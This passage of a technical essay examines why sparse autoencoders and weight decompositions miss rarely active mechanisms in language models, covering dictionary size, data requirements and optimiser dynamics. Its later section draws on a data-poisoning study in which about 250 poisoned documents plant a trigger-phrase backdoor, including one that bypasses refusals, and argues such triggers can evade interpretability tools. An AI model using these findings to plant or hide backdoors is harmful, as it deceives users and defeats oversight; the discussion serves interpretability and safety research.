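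They also looked for signs of the problem in real SAEs. Latents crowded onto one low-dimensional feature should have nearly parallel decoder directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, relatively few latents had a nearly parallel neighbour. In an SAE for Inception-v1, an older image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction did, but these may be duplicate latents, which the training penalty does little to discourage.

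### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet measured how dictionary size affects whether rare concepts have features. Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They preferred concepts with unambiguous one-word names and sought a wide range of frequencies.

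Scaling Monosemanticity tested whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept by giving Claude a short prompt naming the concept and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a human judged whether any of the explanations specifically picked out the concept. The paper estimated the concept's frequency by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for the name with a space on either side. This can overcount names that have other meanings, such as that of the element lead.

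In all four categories, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The threshold frequency, at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent, was similar across categories and always slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The table compares this rule with the allocation model's prediction for $\alpha = 0.5$, with both starting from the same threshold for the smallest dictionary. The last two columns are illustrative calculations.

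| Latents trained | Dead | Alive | Threshold by the rule | Threshold if $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 4.4 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 40 million |

The results support the model's main prediction, that common features receive latents first. But the threshold fell only in roughly inverse proportion to the number of alive latents, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ near zero. Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible link to Zipf's law, the common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the first. The chance of finding a latent for a concept also rose gradually with the concept's frequency, along an S-shaped curve, whereas the model predicts a sharp cut-off.

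Some of that blur could come from measuring frequency by name counts, which only roughly track how often a feature is active. For example, many of the country latents responded to descriptions of a country as well as to its name, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded to text in several languages. Templeton and colleagues also note that they trained the SAEs on data much like Claude's own training data, so they could not tell which dataset's frequencies mattered.

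The same pattern appears in the London boroughs mentioned earlier, where coverage was incomplete even though Claude could name dozens of streets in many of them. Enlarging the dictionary added some new concepts. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, with no counterpart near the same place in the smallest. But other added latents divided up concepts that the smallest dictionary already had, such as San Francisco.

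Extrapolating the rule by a factor of 85 beyond the largest dictionary suggests that a concept seen once in a billion tokens would need about a billion alive latents. If frequencies fell with $\alpha = 0.5$ beyond that dictionary, about 230 million would be enough. Both figures assume that the latents stay alive, but from the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of latents trained grew 32-fold while the number alive grew only about 11-fold.

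### Why more latents may not be enough

The allocation model assumes that training finds the best allocation, but training can fall far short of it. In the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, described above, the SAEs had one latent for every feature, yet three of the four types recovered no more than 9% of the features.

One reason may be that an SAE learns rare features more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyses this for Adam, the optimiser used to train many common SAEs. Suppose there are $K$ features, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common is proportional to $i^{-s}$. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the activity of each feature is already known, the ratio of the fastest to the slowest learning rate across features is at least $K^{s/2}$. With $s = 1$, this ratio is at least 128 for 16,384 features and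 at least 1,000 for a million. A training run long enough to learn the common features could therefore be much too short to learn the rare ones.

The paper proposes a different training rule that divides out each feature's frequency, and proves that under the same assumptions all features are learned at the same rate. The optimiser would then no longer disadvantage rare features, but an SAE still can't learn a feature that never appears in its training data.

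Lack of examples seems to have mattered in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), which compared SAE latents with 312 attributes that people had labelled in photographs of birds. For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues looked for up to three latents that together were active on the right photographs. In an SAE with 256 latents, the matching worked well for cone-shaped bills and brown upperparts. It failed for purple underparts, a rare attribute. None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched latents showed it. Klotz and colleagues conclude that too few photographs showed purple underparts for the SAE to learn a dedicated latent.

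This is one example from a small dictionary, and the SAE had fewer latents than attributes, so a shortage of latents could also explain the failure. Rarity was not the only problem. For orange upperparts, the matched latents responded to orange plumage wherever it was on the bird.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that larger dictionaries don't always help. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. On the bird photographs, two of the four SAE designs matched the attributes best at 256 or 512 latents, and they reconstructed unseen photographs less accurately as the dictionary grew, a sign of overfitting. TopK SAEs matched the attributes better as they grew, up to 2,048 latents. But when the researchers edited photographs to change a single attribute, the matched latents in large TopK dictionaries responded much less reliably than those in small ones. On a more varied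 collection of everyday scenes, larger dictionaries reconstructed unseen images better.

Even an untrained SAE matched more attributes as its dictionary grew, because more latents meant more chance matches. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the untrained SAE's score when they compared dictionary sizes. Without this correction, a larger dictionary can seem to cover more concepts than it does.

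### Dead and rarely active latents

Some of the least active latents in a large dictionary may represent rare features, but a latent can also be inactive for other reasons.

A latent that detected a feature with $p = 10^{-7}$ would have a 37% chance of staying inactive over the ten million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead latents. At $p = 10^{-8}$, the chance would be 90%. The dead latents could therefore include working detectors of very rare features. To estimate how many, suppose that every latent worked and that the $i$th most active fired on one token in $i$, which roughly matches the threshold rule. About 47% of the latents in the largest dictionary and 2% of those in the middle one would then have stayed inactive over the sample. The actual shares of dead latents were 65% and 35%. On these assumptions, the short sample could explain many of the dead latents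 in the largest dictionary, but most of those in the middle one must be dead for some other reason.

Some dead latents also point in the directions of common features. In several Gemma Scope SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found 10 to 100 latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined closely, the neighbour never fired, even over 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or single letters, which are common. They have no firm explanation, but wonder whether the SAE began to divide up a continuous feature and then silenced one latent of each pair because this reduced the sparsity penalty.

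A latent that fires occasionally can be just as misleading, because it may represent only a small range of a common continuous feature's values. In the simulation described above, about 97 million latents shared the most frequent feature. If each value of that feature activated only a few of them, each latent would fire on a few in 100 million of the feature's occurrences. A latent may also respond to a combination of common features. If two independent features each occur on one token in 1,000, a latent that fires only when both are present will fire on one token in a million.

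Some rarely active latents may represent nothing useful. The dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained on a small language model had a separate cluster of latents that fired far less often than the rest. Retraining such a dictionary on a similar model produced a cluster in which nearly all the latents read almost the same direction in the activations, whereas detectors for thousands of different rare features would need different directions. These latents may have been on their way to becoming dead. If a latent doesn't help with reconstruction, the sparsity penalty keeps pushing it to fire less often, and its final frequency may depend mainly on when training stopped.

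Researchers can bring many dead latents back into use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a method for TopK SAEs that adds a second loss to train dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents miss. The number of active latents measures how much of the dictionary is in use, but the review notes that it doesn't show whether those latents correspond to features of the model. This is hard to determine for a rarely active latent, because one that fires once in a million tokens provides only about ten examples in ten million tokens of text.

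### The "dark matter" of neural networks

Chris Olah's July 2024 note on "dark matter", an informal Anthropic research update, gives two reasons besides the San Francisco coffee shops to think that most features may still be missing. Claude could identify Olah, yet the dictionaries were far from having a latent for him. Networks may also have features that each recall one memorised piece of text, and these features could be very numerous and extremely rare.

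Olah compares dictionary learning to a telescope that first shows the brightest stars and, as it improves, fainter ones. He thinks features below some frequency may remain impossible to resolve without a major breakthrough. He suggests researchers might study these features indirectly, as astronomers first inferred dark matter from its effects.

The two power laws lead to different estimates of how rare these features would be. By his estimate of at least a hundred times more features, a dictionary would have to grow from about 13 million alive latents to 1.3 billion. If frequency falls in proportion to rank, as the Claude results suggest, the rarest of these features would be 100 times rarer than any already found. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they would be 1,000 times rarer.

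The argument depends on a network having a separate feature for each thing it has learned about. But a network could represent a coffee shop by combining features for its street, type of business and name, just as several latents can jointly specify New York City. In that case, the dictionary may be missing far fewer features than Claude's knowledge suggests. The coffee shop and borough examples don't settle this, because they show only that Claude has learned about things for which no latent was found.

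Olah also says in passing that the missing features would be less important because they are uncommon. They do affect the loss less on average, but premise 5 is about what a mechanism does on the few inputs where it acts.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" differently in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, to mean the variance in the activations that an SAE fails to explain. They found that a linear function of the original activations could predict much of this error. Missing rare features may contribute to the unexplained variance, but so do features already in the dictionary, because the sparsity penalty makes an SAE underestimate their strength. Templeton and colleagues believe this underestimation significantly harms SAEs however many features they have learned. The share of variance left unexplained therefore doesn't measure how many rare features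 are missing.

Computation is one limit on how large a dictionary researchers can build. The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so a dictionary 100 times larger needs about 100 times as much computation, even without more data. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computation than training the model itself, which they considered unworkable. They suggested dividing the dictionary among specialised parts so that each latent needs less computation, or finding ways to learn rare features from fewer examples.

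## How much data is needed to recover a rare mechanism

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature would have to learn those features from a finite number of tokens. Rare mechanisms create three problems. A mechanism may never act in the training data, it may act too few times for the method to estimate its direction, or its occurrences may be so far apart that the optimiser loses what it learned from earlier ones. The calculations in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.

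### The chance that a mechanism never acts

If a mechanism acts independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it never acts in $n$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

A 95% chance of at least one occurrence therefore requires about $3/p$ tokens, or 3 million at $p = 10^{-6}$ and 3 billion at $p = 10^{-9}$.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran their weight decomposition on 13.1 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 64 sequences, each 512 tokens long). For comparison, they trained transcoders on the same network, using 500 million tokens for each. Transcoders are sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input.

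| Training run | Tokens | Expected occurrences at $p = 10^{-6}$ | Expected occurrences at $p = 10^{-9}$ | Chance of no occurrence at $p = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decomposition | 13.1 billion | 13,100 | 13 | 2 in a million |
| Transcoder | 500 million | 500 | 0.5 | 61% |

Real occurrences are not independent, because an unusual name or phrase tends to recur within a document. Suppose a mechanism acts ten times in each document where it acts at all. The 13 expected occurrences then come from an average of 1.3 documents, and the chance that the longer run misses the mechanism entirely rises to 27%.

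### How many occurrences fix a direction

One occurrence is not enough to learn a feature's direction, because other features are active on the same token. Suppose that the rare feature contributes a vector of length 1 and everything else contributes a vector with a squared length of 100, pointing in an unrelated direction each time. This matches the earlier example of 100 active features of size 1. If someone marks $k$ occurrences and averages the activation vectors, the feature's contribution stays at length 1 while the squared length of the rest falls to $100/k$. The squared cosine between the average and the true direction is then

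$$\frac{1}{1 + 100/k} = \frac{k}{k+100}.$$

Reaching a squared cosine of 0.9 requires 900 occurrences, or $900/p$ tokens. If a dictionary already explains 80% of the other activity, only 20 units of it remain to average out, so 180 occurrences are enough.

| Unrelated squared length | Occurrences needed | Tokens at $p = 10^{-6}$ | Tokens at $p = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 900 million | 900 billion |
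| 20 | 180 | 180 million | 180 billion |

By this measure, the decomposition run had about 15 times the larger data requirement for one-in-a-million mechanisms. Its data would be insufficient below a frequency somewhere between $p = 7 \times 10^{-8}$ and $p = 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$. At $p = 10^{-9}$, averaging 13 occurrences would give a squared cosine of 0.12, or 0.39 with most of the other activity explained. The comparison is loose because the calculation is about directions in activations. A subcomponent also reads along a direction, but it learns from changes in the network's output, which may contain more or less unrelated activity.

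Averaging over more occurrences doesn't separate a rare feature from another feature that often occurs with it. Suppose that a companion feature of size 1, in a perpendicular direction, is present on half of the rare feature's occurrences and almost nowhere else. The average contains half of the companion however many occurrences go into it, so its squared cosine with the rare feature's direction never exceeds 0.8. A dictionary that already has a latent for the companion can subtract it. Otherwise, the method has to use the difference between the occurrences with the companion and those without it.

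The calculation also assumes that someone has marked the occurrences. In an SAE, only the latent itself can mark them, and it has to fire on the right tokens before it can learn from them. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, limiting false firings to one per million tokens required a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, or 0.74. A latent whose cosine with the feature is 0.74 responds to the feature at about that strength, so it would catch half of the occurrences and fire falsely twice for every one it caught. By the formula above, reaching that cosine takes about 120 marked occurrences. A latent that starts with a cosine of 0.34, which is what 13 occurrences give, would fire falsely on about 1.4% of all tokens if its threshold were low enough to catch half of the occurrences. That is some 28,000 false firings for each occurrence of a one-in-a-million feature that it caught.

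### Whether the optimiser keeps what it has learned

Each step of the decomposition run used 32,768 tokens. A mechanism with $p = 10^{-6}$ therefore acts about once every 31 steps, and one with $p = 10^{-9}$ about once every 30,500. Between two occurrences of the rarer mechanism, the optimiser makes about 30,500 updates using data on which that mechanism is inactive.

The training settings determine what happens to the weights between occurrences of the mechanism. With a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to 40% of its value over 30,500 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues used no weight decay in the decomposition, so their subcomponents did not shrink this way. Their learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value, averaging 55% of that value over the run. Thirteen occurrences spread over the run would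 therefore have about as much effect as seven at the full rate. They also capped the size of the gradient for the subcomponents, which limits how far a large error can make up for a mechanism's rarity.

The Adam optimiser divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the settings that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for their SAEs, the second average fades over roughly 1,000 steps. If a latent receives gradients only when its feature occurs, and the feature occurs far less than once in 1,000 steps, both averages are close to zero by the next occurrence. A single gradient then moves each weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total, almost regardless of the gradient's size.

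At their learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, that is about 0.01 per weight. A vector of length 1 in their 768 dimensions has entries of about 0.036, so one occurrence can shift a latent by a quarter of its length, mostly towards the unrelated contents of one token. The latent ends up as an average over perhaps its last few dozen occurrences, but a good direction takes hundreds. A lower learning rate would average over more occurrences, but the latent would also need more of them to move away from its starting point. If the latent fires falsely between genuine occurrences, the gradients from those false firings keep the second average up, so each genuine occurrence moves the latent less.

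The extra loss that researchers use to revive dead latents, described earlier, could make matters worse. Suppose the training code counts a latent as dead after a million samples without firing. A perfect detector for a feature with $p = 10^{-7}$ would not fire in 90% of such periods, and the extra loss would then train it on samples that don't contain its feature. The extra loss doesn't always revive ordinary latents either. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only 15 active latents per sample, many latents still fired only occasionally, far too seldom to count as alive. They suspect that training had reached a poor local minimum.

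Training on the same text several times would help the optimiser, because each occurrence would be repeated. It would help much less with recovering the direction, since 13 occurrences repeated a hundred times still provide only 13 sets of unrelated activity to average out. Larger batches would include more occurrences per step, but at $p = 10^{-9}$ a batch would need a billion tokens to contain one on average. Choosing training text in which the mechanism is active more often raises $p$, which eases all three problems.

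People also need examples to interpret what a method finds. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label each subcomponent from up to 30 examples of it in use. They did this only for the 10,000 subcomponents that fired most often, because the others fired too rarely for reliable labels. Collecting 30 examples at $p = 10^{-9}$ would take 30 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the decomposition used.

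### What dictionary-learning theory requires

Mathematicians studied how much data it takes to recover a dictionary well before anyone trained one on a language model. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) assumed that the dictionary has as many elements as dimensions, so there is no superposition, and that every sample is a noiseless sum of a few elements. They proved that a number of samples proportional to $m \log m$, where $m$ is the number of elements, is enough to determine which elements each sample contains and how strongly.

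Even when the data contain enough information, a practical algorithm may not be able to extract it. The ER-SpUD algorithm looks for readings of the samples that are zero as often as possible, since such a reading is likely to respond to a single element. Błasiok and Nelson (2016), in *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm*, report that the original guarantee needed about $m^2 \log^2 m$ samples. They prove that the original algorithm needs about $m^{1.99}$ samples even for a small chance of success, while a slight variant succeeds with probability $1-\delta$ from about $m \log(m/\delta)$, which reduces the data needed by a factor of nearly $m$. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) also proves that a modified version works with a number of samples proportional to $m \log m$.

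These bounds contain no term for the least-used element, because the model uses every element with the same probability, $\theta$. The original guarantee allows $\theta$ to be as low as about $1/m$. At that value, $m \log m$ samples contain each element about $\log m$ times. For a million elements, ignoring constants, that is about 14 occurrences each, while the original guarantee would require about 190 million.

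The logarithm has a simple explanation. No method can recover an element that never occurs, and if element $i$ has its own frequency $p_i$, the expected number of absent elements is

$$\sum_i e^{-p_i n} \;\le\; m\, e^{-p_{\min} n}.$$

To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n = \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{p_{\min}}.$$

The rarest element therefore largely determines the amount of data, and the number of elements matters only through a logarithm. With a million elements, the rarest at $p = 10^{-9}$, and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 17 billion tokens, slightly more than the decomposition run used. But that amount ensures only that every element occurs. The classical results need so few occurrences because their samples are exact and their elements don't overlap in superposition, so there is no unrelated activity to average out.

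A more recent theorem does cover superposition. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen and colleagues prove that a dataset determines its features, up to small errors, under conditions that don't require the features to be random. Two of these conditions are that there are at least as many data points as features and that no two features occur together too often. Of the data points that contain a given feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below $1/\sqrt{m}$.

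The condition on shared occurrences is harder to meet for rare features. If a feature occurs $k$ times and another feature is present even once among them, the share is at least $1/k$, so the condition can hold only if $k$ is far above $\sqrt{m}$. With a million features, each would need well over 1,000 occurrences, which is at least as demanding as the averaging estimate above. The condition is sufficient, but features may be recoverable without it. However, in simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that recovery by their training method fell sharply as the share approached $1/\sqrt{m}$, or $1/16$.

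Other results assume unlimited data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that the most compact sparse description of a network's activations is unique if the features combine in a rich enough variety of ways. By their definition, the variety is rich enough if, for every set of $K$ features, the activations using exactly that set don't fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. No finite dataset meets this condition when $K$ is 2 or more, because a separate line through each data point covers the dataset. Their theorem on which features a dictionary of limited size recovers, described earlier, also concerns the average loss over a distribution, and neither theorem gives the number of tokens needed.

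### Tests on artificial data

Artificial data should make it easiest to measure how recovery depends on frequency, because the researcher knows every feature and when it occurs. But even the rarest features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark occur about 100,000 times in the standard training run of 200 million samples, so the benchmark doesn't test how few occurrences are enough for recovery.

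Too few occurrences can't explain why every type of SAE still fell short on this benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature with the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers, trained with labels on 1.6 million samples, reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAEs trained on 125 times as much data without labels, so the labels evidently helped more than the extra data. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which makes latents more likely to mix features. The benchmark has this shortage by design, because real dictionaries are also too small.

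The benchmark's scores don't show which features are missing. One score pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages how closely their directions agree, so with 4,096 latents, only 4,096 features enter the average. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same artificial data to check other tests of SAEs, includes an ideal dictionary made of the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features. This dictionary scores a perfect 1.0 on both direction and F1, although it lacks three quarters of the features. The paper assumes that the 35 SAEs it trains learn roughly those same 4,096 features. The allocation argument makes this plausible, but it is a premise of the paper's tests, not a measurement of recovery by frequency.

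The artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer because it included much rarer features. But both false firing and a shortage of examples affect the recovery of such features. Separating the two effects would require varying the amount of data while keeping the frequencies fixed. This would take little compute on the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, because the rarest features would each occur about 900 times in 1.8 million samples. Repeating those samples until the SAE had trained for the usual number of steps would also separate the effect of too few distinct examples from that of too little training. Testing features with $p = 10^{-6}$ at 100,000 occurrences each would take 100 billion samples, or five to seven days on one processor, based on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's figure of 15 to 20 minutes for a standard run.

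Researchers don't usually choose the amount of training data based on the rarest feature they hope to find. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions in their benchmark, they followed earlier advice and scaled the number of samples by the 0.6 power of the change, to account for the change in the SAE's parameter count. Suppose the same rule applied to the number of latents. By the threshold rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, reaching features 1,000 times rarer takes about 1,000 times as many latents, but the 0.6-power rule would supply only 63 times as much data. The rarest features the larger dictionary could reach would then appear about a sixteenth as many times during its training as the smaller dictionary's rarest features did during its own.

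## Why the network learned what the decomposition misses

Premise 1, that networks contain mechanisms that rarely act, faces a strong objection. The network, like the decomposition, was trained to minimise an average loss over tokens. A mechanism too rare for the decomposition to capture should therefore have been too rare for the network to learn, so the decomposition would miss nothing.

The two kinds of training do resemble each other. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath note that their account of how an SAE allocates latents, to the most common features first, mirrors an earlier account of how networks acquire skills. The objection fails only if networks can learn rarer things than decompositions can find. Networks might be able to do so for four reasons: a network usually trains on more data, its loss rewards correct predictions, its data may have been unusually concentrated, and it can combine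 mechanisms learned separately.

### The quantization model

In the earlier account, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, called quanta, which the network has either learned or not. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. In their model, the $k$-th most common quantum is needed to predict text with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the same power law as in the SAE account. If every quantum lowers the loss equally when used, the best network of a given size learns the most common quanta first, and its remaining loss after learning $n$ of them is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

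Data can also limit what the network learns. Suppose that it needs $\tau$ examples of a quantum, and that it trains on $D$ tokens. The rarest quantum it can learn then has frequency

$$p_{\min} = \frac{\tau}{D}.$$

Michaud, Liu and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, the most common about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Each subtask required working out whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned more subtasks when they were larger or trained on more data. They learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and each one fairly abruptly.

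In real language models, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several different model sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute to a single prediction. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives the power law from assumptions about the data, but its model suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. The frequency $\tau/D$ is therefore better understood as a rough scale than as a sharp cut-off.

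### More data, and why the count matters

If a decomposition needs $\tau'$ occurrences of a mechanism and trains on $D'$ tokens, it can miss mechanisms that the network learned when

$$\frac{\tau}{D} < p < \frac{\tau'}{D'}.$$

Suppose a network trains on 10 trillion tokens and its decomposition on 10 billion, and both need 250 occurrences of a mechanism to learn it. The network can learn mechanisms with frequencies down to $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$, but the decomposition can learn only those down to $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$. Michaud, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. If $\alpha$ had that value over the whole range, and the network had enough capacity, the network would contain about 590 times as many mechanisms as the decomposition could find.

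The figure of 250 comes from a backdoor experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and did not work with 100.

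For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the trigger appears once in each document, it occurs about once per billion tokens. If a decomposition were trained on a random sample of ten billion of those tokens, the sample would contain the trigger about ten times, while clean text would not contain it at all.

These results make sense if what the network learns depends on the total effect of the examples over the whole run. Leaving out a mechanism adds $p \times e$ to the average loss per token, but over $D$ tokens this comes to

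$$D \times p \times e = \text{number of occurrences} \times e.$$

Adding clean text lowers $p$ and raises $D$ by the same factor, so the total stays the same. Clean text also produces little gradient for weights that matter only when the trigger is present, so it does little to undo what the network has learned. But when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, slowly weakened. They tested only a narrow set of behaviours and did not examine whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

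The total number of occurrences also matters for a decomposition, so it favours the network only when the network trains on more occurrences or needs fewer of them to learn the mechanism.

### What a correct prediction is worth

A network may need fewer occurrences of a rare mechanism than a decomposition does, because each one has a larger relative effect on the network's loss. Suppose that a mechanism with $p = 10^{-6}$ raises the probability of the correct next token from one in 1,000 to nearly 1. This reduces the loss by about 10 bits whenever the mechanism acts, or $10^{-5}$ bits per token on average. If the network's mean loss is 2 bits per token, the reduction is 5 parts per million. In the earlier SAE example, missing a feature of the same frequency added 5 parts per 100 million to the mean squared error. By this rough measure, the mechanism affects the network's loss 100 times more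 than the SAE's.

The network's loss also focuses training on tokens the network still predicts badly, because the gradient on the correct token's score equals one minus the probability the network gave that token. The gradient is about 1,000 times larger for a token predicted with probability 0.001 than for one predicted with probability 0.999. In the Pythia models, Michaud, Liu and colleagues found that losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the mean, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. An SAE, by contrast, leaves some error on nearly every token, so common features keep competing with rare ones throughout training.

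This advantage has limits. Some high-loss tokens are unpredictable, and their gradients are noise. The parameter decompositions described earlier also train on changes in the network's output, so they share much of the advantage. The saving is still multiplied by $p$, so a stronger incentive lowers the minimum frequency but doesn't eliminate it.

### Why fitting rare examples lowers the average loss

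Networks often fit examples that look useless for predicting anything else. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains how this can reduce the average error on new data. It models a dataset of $n$ examples as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. Many subpopulations contribute only one example. Some of these are so rare that fitting their example barely helps, while others have a frequency of around $1/n$, so fitting their example lowers the expected error by on the order of $1/n$. A learning algorithm can't distinguish the two cases from one example, so it does best to fit both.

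In Feldman's illustration, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. An algorithm that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

Feldman's account answers the objection because the benefit appears in the average. An SAE has less to gain from a single example than a classifier does, because only the classifier's examples come with the correct answer. But Feldman's result concerns classification, and it assumes that other examples don't reveal the rare ones' labels. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

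There is some evidence that language models contain narrowly used structures of this kind. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked directions in the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, by curvature. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Earlier work had associated memorised examples with high curvature, but the sharp directions differ from one memorised example to another, so each looks flat when averaged over about 20 million tokens.

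Removing the flattest directions greatly reduced the model's recitation of memorised text. It also harmed arithmetic and factual recall, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text. The network had therefore learned structures that mattered for particular tasks, even though an average over data ranked them near the bottom. The experiment removed many directions together, so it doesn't show how often any single mechanism acts.

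### The cost of storing rare features

A network also needs capacity to represent what it learns. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a trade-off between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference that feature causes. Two features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The network can then recover either feature when only one is active, and makes errors only when both are.

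Suppose that a rare feature with frequency $p$ shares a dimension with an independent, more common feature of frequency $P$. If the strength of each varies evenly between 0 and 2 when active, a calculation in *Emergent phases of superposition* gives

$$\text{benefit} = \tfrac{4}{3}p - p^2, \qquad \text{cost} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,p\,P.$$

When $p$ is small, the harm from storing the features together is a fraction $P$ of the benefit, however rare the feature is. If both features have frequency $p$, the benefit is proportional to $p$ and the harm to $p^2$, so storing rarer features together does less harm relative to the benefit.

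For many equally frequent features, the width needed to represent them all grows roughly as $\bar{E}\log(n/\bar{E})$, where $n$ is the number of features and $\bar{E}$ is the average number active at once. With 50 active at once, going from 10,000 features to 10 billion makes each feature a million times rarer but requires less than four times the width. A dictionary with one latent per feature would have to be a million times larger.

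This favours the network, but it doesn't guarantee that the network represents every rare feature. When the frequencies differ, the network needs more width to represent all the features, and it represents the rarest ones last, so a network that is too narrow leaves them out.

### Training on concentrated data

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can make a mechanism common during training even though it almost never acts on typical text. If 250 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples contain text that triggers the mechanism, the network trains on such text once every 40 examples on average. A decomposition trained only on typical text may never include the mechanism, however many tokens it is trained on.

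Souly and colleagues also tested backdoors in fine-tuning by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The network therefore doesn't need a high proportion of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. The proportion matters here because the network's training data and the decomposition's can differ completely in how often they contain the trigger.

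This is the clearest answer to the objection, which assumes that both averages are over similar data.

### Combining mechanisms learned separately

A network can also behave in ways that never occurred in its training data. Two features may occur together far less often than either does alone, but the network may still handle the combination correctly after learning each feature separately.

Zhou, Ma and Ge tested this in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), using networks that add the numbers shown in three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but the training data also included ten unfamiliar characters, each with a value from 0 to 9 and shown only once. The test images contained two of these characters together, a combination absent from the training data.

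Three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18. When strong weight decay stopped them from memorising the training data, their losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth network, which mixed the images from its first layer, had a loss of about 23 even when it memorised the training data. Combination therefore depended on both memorisation and architecture. Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models, where features learned separately combine automatically. Neither result shows how often large language models combine features in this way.

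Combining features explains how a network can have behaviours too rare for it to learn directly from its training data. It gives less support to the idea that the decomposition lacks a part, because a dictionary might have good latents for two features even if researchers don't know what the network does when both are active.

### Where the objection succeeds

The objection is strongest for a mechanism that would act only a few times in the network's training data, improve predictions only slightly and not arise from other mechanisms. The network probably never learned it, so the decomposition should not include it.

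A network can also fail to learn rare facts when the training data contain so many that together they need more capacity than it can spare. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of their facts, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. Recall began to improve steadily only when the biographies' share exceeded about 30%.

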